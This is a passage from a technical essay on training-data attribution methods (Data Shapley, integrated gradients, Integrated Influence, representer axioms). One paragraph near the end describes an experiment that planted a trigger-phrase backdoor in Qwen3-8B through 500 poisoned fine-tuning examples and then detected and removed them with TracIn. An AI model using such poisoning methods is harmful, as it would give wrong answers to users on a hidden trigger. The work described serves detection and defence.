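As $v_0$ shows, $V(S)$ is undefined until we specify how to train on $S$. Suppose every run on the dataset with $A$ and $B$ starts at $(0,1)$ instead of the origin. The output is then 1 with no data or with $A$ alone, and 2 whenever $B$ is included. This makes $A$ a null player, so its value must be zero. If every run starts from the finished model, the output is 2 for every subset, and even $B$ is a null player. The null-player condition has the same gap as Sensitivity(a). Ghorbani and Zou accept that values depend on the learning algorithm,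 which they treat as one of three ingredients to specify, along with the training data and the performance measure.

They can't train on every subset of a realistic dataset, so they sample random orders of the examples. In each order, they add examples until the score is close enough to the full dataset's score, then assign the remaining examples a value of zero. An estimated value of zero may therefore come from stopping early.

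In their tests on three datasets with wrong labels, checking examples in order from lowest value to highest uncovered the errors faster than leave-one-out did. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but did about as well as random inspection for the other two models. This is good evidence that the values help find bad data, but it doesn't show whether the zeros belong to null players.

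*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) objects that values based on retraining are not designed to measure contributions to one specific model. Its alternative computes Shapley values during a single run and includes that run's random choices and data order in the definition of $V$, so recomputing the values for that run gives the same result. This suits a developer who wants to know about one model, and it measures something different from Ghorbani and Zou's version.

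### Integrating along a path

Integrated gradients satisfy an axiom called completeness: the scores sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If $\gamma(t)$ is a path from $x'$ to $x$, feature $i$ gets

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus implies that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. If only one feature differs from the baseline, the others don't change along the straight path that integrated gradients uses, so they get zero attribution. The changed feature therefore gets the whole difference, so this form of completeness implies Sensitivity(a).

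Sundararajan and colleagues require $F$ to be continuous everywhere and its partial derivatives to be integrable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a case where the integral does not exist. For $F=\max(x_1,x_2)$ and the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the partial derivatives are undefined at every point on the path.

For training data, the natural path raises an example's weight from zero to one. Integrating along this path repairs some failures of the influence function. In the earlier run with two full-step visits to $P$, the final parameter was $8w-4w^2$. Its derivative, $8-8w$, is zero at full weight, but integrating it from $w=0$ to $w=1$ gives 4, which is exactly what $P$ contributes.

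The repair fails when the model is trained to convergence on $A$ and $B$, as it did for the earlier model with a single example. The output is 2 at every positive weight on $A$ and 1.5 at zero weight. $F$ is therefore discontinuous at $w_A=0$, and integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 0.5.

A small penalty on the parameters restores continuity but leaves a numerical problem. With the penalty of 0.01 used earlier, the output is

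$$F(w_A)=\frac{2w_A+0.03}{1.01w_A+0.0201},$$

which rises by 0.478 as $w_A$ goes from 0 to 1. About 85% of the rise comes before the weight reaches 0.1. Someone who adds up ten evenly spaced derivatives, at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, gets 0.11. An accurate answer needs many steps close to zero, and each step needs its own trained model.

### Integrated Influence

Yang and colleagues keep every example at full weight and move the targets instead. Their baseline dataset has the same inputs as the training set, with a baseline target $\bar y_i$ in place of each $y_i$. A target path $\rho_i(t)$ runs from $\bar y_i$ at $t=0$ to $y_i$ at $t=1$, and $\theta(t)$ is the best set of parameters for the targets at $t$. The Integrated Influence of example $i$ is

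$$I(i)=-\int_0^1 G(t)\,H(t)^{-1}J_i(t)\,\rho_i'(t)\,dt.$$

Here $G$ is the gradient of the test loss, $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, and $J_i$ is the rate at which the example's gradient changes with its target. The scores sum to the test loss of the finished model minus the test loss of a model trained on the baseline dataset.

Moving the targets avoids the jump. In the dataset with $A$ and $B$, the prediction at $(0,1)$ is $y_B-y_A$ for any targets. If the prediction is the measured output and both targets start at zero, $A$ gets −1 and $B$ gets 3, for a total of 2, as completeness requires.

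The result now depends mostly on the choice of baseline. If $G$ and $H$ stay constant along the path, the integral reduces to the difference between the example's gradient at its real target and at its baseline target. If the gradient at the baseline target is also zero, the integral becomes the influence function. Under squared error, that baseline target is the model's prediction, so a perfectly fitted example has the same target at both ends of the path.

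This is why the influence function gives no credit to the fitted point on Yang and colleagues' curve, which is a sum of sinc functions (ripples that die away on both sides). A baseline that moves the point's target off the curve can give it credit.

#### Choosing the baseline by unlearning

Setting all the targets to a constant, or shuffling them, would take the baseline far from the original data and make the numerical approximation worse. Yang and colleagues instead look for a model that has unlearned the test example:

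$$\theta'=\arg\min_\theta\big[-L_{\text{test}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big].$$

The predictions of $\theta'$ on the training inputs become the baseline targets. In practice, the method runs only a few passes of this optimisation, uses a straight path, and trains for one pass on each intermediate dataset.

For $A$ and $B$, with half the squared error as the loss, a test target of 1 and $\lambda=8$, the unlearned parameters are $(0.5,3)$ and the baseline targets are 0.5 and 3.5. The test loss falls from 2 to 0.5 along the path, and $A$ and $B$ each score −0.75. But if the test target is 2, which the finished model predicts exactly, both gradients are zero at the start. The optimisation then leaves the parameters unchanged, the baseline targets equal the real ones, and every score is zero. So when the model already predicts a test example perfectly, unlearning that example brings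 back the zero that the method was meant to remove.

A target baseline can also miss the effect of an example's input. If we change $A$'s target to 0 and keep the zero-target baseline, $A$'s target stays constant along the path, so $A$ gets zero attribution. Yet deleting $A$ and retraining from the origin lowers the output from 3 to 1.5, because $A$ was keeping $\theta_1$ at zero.

#### The experiments

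Yang and colleagues first tested the method on linear regression with 100 training examples and ten features. These are the linear datamodeling scores, the rank correlations with the results of retraining on random subsets:

| Noise in training and test targets | Integrated Influence | Influence function | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
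| 1 and 0.1 | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 |

The method has a clear advantage when the training targets are noisy, including with Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than normal (Gaussian) noise.

For a small network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits, all four methods scored low, with 0.16 for Integrated Influence, 0.14 for TracIn, 0.11 for TRAK (a method that compresses gradients with random projections) and 0.10 for the influence function. In a search for wrong labels among 1,000 images, Integrated Influence had an area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) of 0.885 on MNIST, compared with 0.869 for the influence function. On CIFAR-10 it had 0.736, compared with 0.728 for TRAK.

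Researchers can also use the baseline to ask contrastive questions. For a handwritten 4 that looked like a 9, Yang and colleagues used one baseline that made "4" less likely and another that made it more likely. The training images that counted most against "4" were all 9s that resembled the handwritten 4.

Two details limit what we can conclude about moving targets from these results. First, the linear datamodeling score compares models trained on different subsets, so it evaluates a relabelling method by how well it predicts the effects of deletion. Second, for classification, Yang and colleagues multiply each intermediate target by the original label to avoid very large gradients. This leaves a single non-zero entry, $c$, for the labelled class. Under cross-entropy, such a target gives $c$ times the ordinary loss, so moving the target in these experiments amounts to changing the example's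 weight, from the probability that the unlearned model assigns to its label up to one.

### Axioms about scores alone

*Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) proposes axioms designed for training examples. Here $\phi(x_i\to x)$ is the score of training example $i$ for the prediction $f(x)$.

- Efficiency: the scores of all the training examples for $x$ sum to $f(x)$.
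- Self-explanation: if an example's score for its own prediction is zero, its score for every other prediction is zero.
- Symmetric zero: for two examples with non-zero scores for themselves, if the first has a zero score for the second, the second has a zero score for the first.
- Symmetric cycle: going round any cycle of examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions.
- Continuity: an example's score changes continuously with the test input.
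- Irreducibility: the table of scores among any set of training examples has a non-negative determinant.

They prove that the last five hold exactly when $\phi(x_i\to x)=\alpha_iK(x_i,x)$, where $\alpha_i$ is the example's overall importance and $K$ is a positive-definite kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. (Read literally, irreducibility for a single example rules out a negative score for itself, and so the negative importances that the theorem allows.)

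None of the six axioms specifies what removing a training example means. Tsai and colleagues compare the self-explanation axiom to the dummy axiom and describe it in terms of a label that has no impact on the model's prediction. But the formal condition concerns only a score, so a method that gives an example a score of zero everywhere satisfies it, whatever effect the example had in training.

The model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 3 shows how much room this leaves. Its kernel is 1/3 for every pair of inputs. Three choices of importance give three familiar scores, here with the sign of what the example adds to the prediction:

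| Importance | Scores | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Target minus prediction: −1, 0, 1 | −1/3, 0, 1/3 | First-order influence |
| The same, divided by one minus the leverage: −1.5, 0, 1.5 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Target: 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | Relabelling to zero |

All three have the product form, but they differ on whether the middle example gets zero. Of the three, only the last row satisfies efficiency, because its scores sum to the prediction of 2. Other scores would satisfy it too. For example, using the prediction as every example's importance gives scores of 2/3 each, which also sum to 2.

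Tsai and colleagues had to use a separate deletion test to choose between methods. They removed between 2% and 10% of the training data, starting with the examples that scored as most harmful to a prediction, retrained, and measured how far the prediction score rose. With one kernel on MNIST, the average rise was 1.88, 2.41 or 3.52, depending on how they computed the importances. The largest of these came from accumulating loss derivatives over the training run. TracIn had the highest average on MNIST, 4.20, but it uses a different kernel at each checkpoint and so doesn't fit the theorem's form.

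### Choosing the counterfactual for the question

Retraining without an example is the counterfactual for what that example contributed. The randomness in training should be fixed if the question is about one released model, and averaged over if it is about the training procedure. Ghorbani and Zou also wanted to pay people, such as patients, for their data. Averaging over subsets is defensible for that purpose, because otherwise a person whose records happen to duplicate another's would get nothing.

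*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* groups altering an example with removing it, but for $A$ the two had opposite effects. When debugging, an engineer who plans to correct a label should test the corrected label, and one who plans to drop the example should retrain without it.

If the aim is only to list suspicious labels for a person to check, the best score is the one that finds the most errors. Li and colleagues put wrong labels on 20% of a CIFAR-10 training set. Measuring the correct class's logit instead of the loss raised TracIn's average precision from 0.35 to 0.60, but lowered that of an approximate influence function from 0.54 to 0.42.

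They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. TracIn found these 500 examples with an average precision of 0.87 when it used the answer's logit and 0.48 when it used the loss on the whole response. Removing the 500 examples ranked highest by the logit version cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to 5%, about the same as removing all the planted examples. The removal experiment fits the question here, because the engineer wants a model that doesn't respond to the trigger.

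When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the model should be compared with one retrained without everything that person supplied, including copies. *GUDA* also defines its target for groups by retraining on the remaining data. Adding up the effects of removing single examples can understate the effect of removing them together, as the two copies of $A$ showed. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points to the opposite error, where additive scores give near-duplicates too much weight.

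A zero effect on one output is not enough to satisfy a deletion request either. Retraining without $Q$ left the measured prediction the same but changed another, so the model trained with $Q$ differs from one trained without it.

An auditor who did not train the model may be unable to retrain it. With only the final model and the training data, the auditor can instead train the final model further. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* also describes an intermediate level of access, in which the auditor has saved checkpoints and can use them to trace an example's effect through the training run.

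$A$ scores zero under further training. The auditor can report that continuing to train with or without $A$ makes no difference, but cannot report that $A$ contributed nothing to the model. To investigate that claim, the auditor would have to ask the developer for the training code, or at least the checkpoints.
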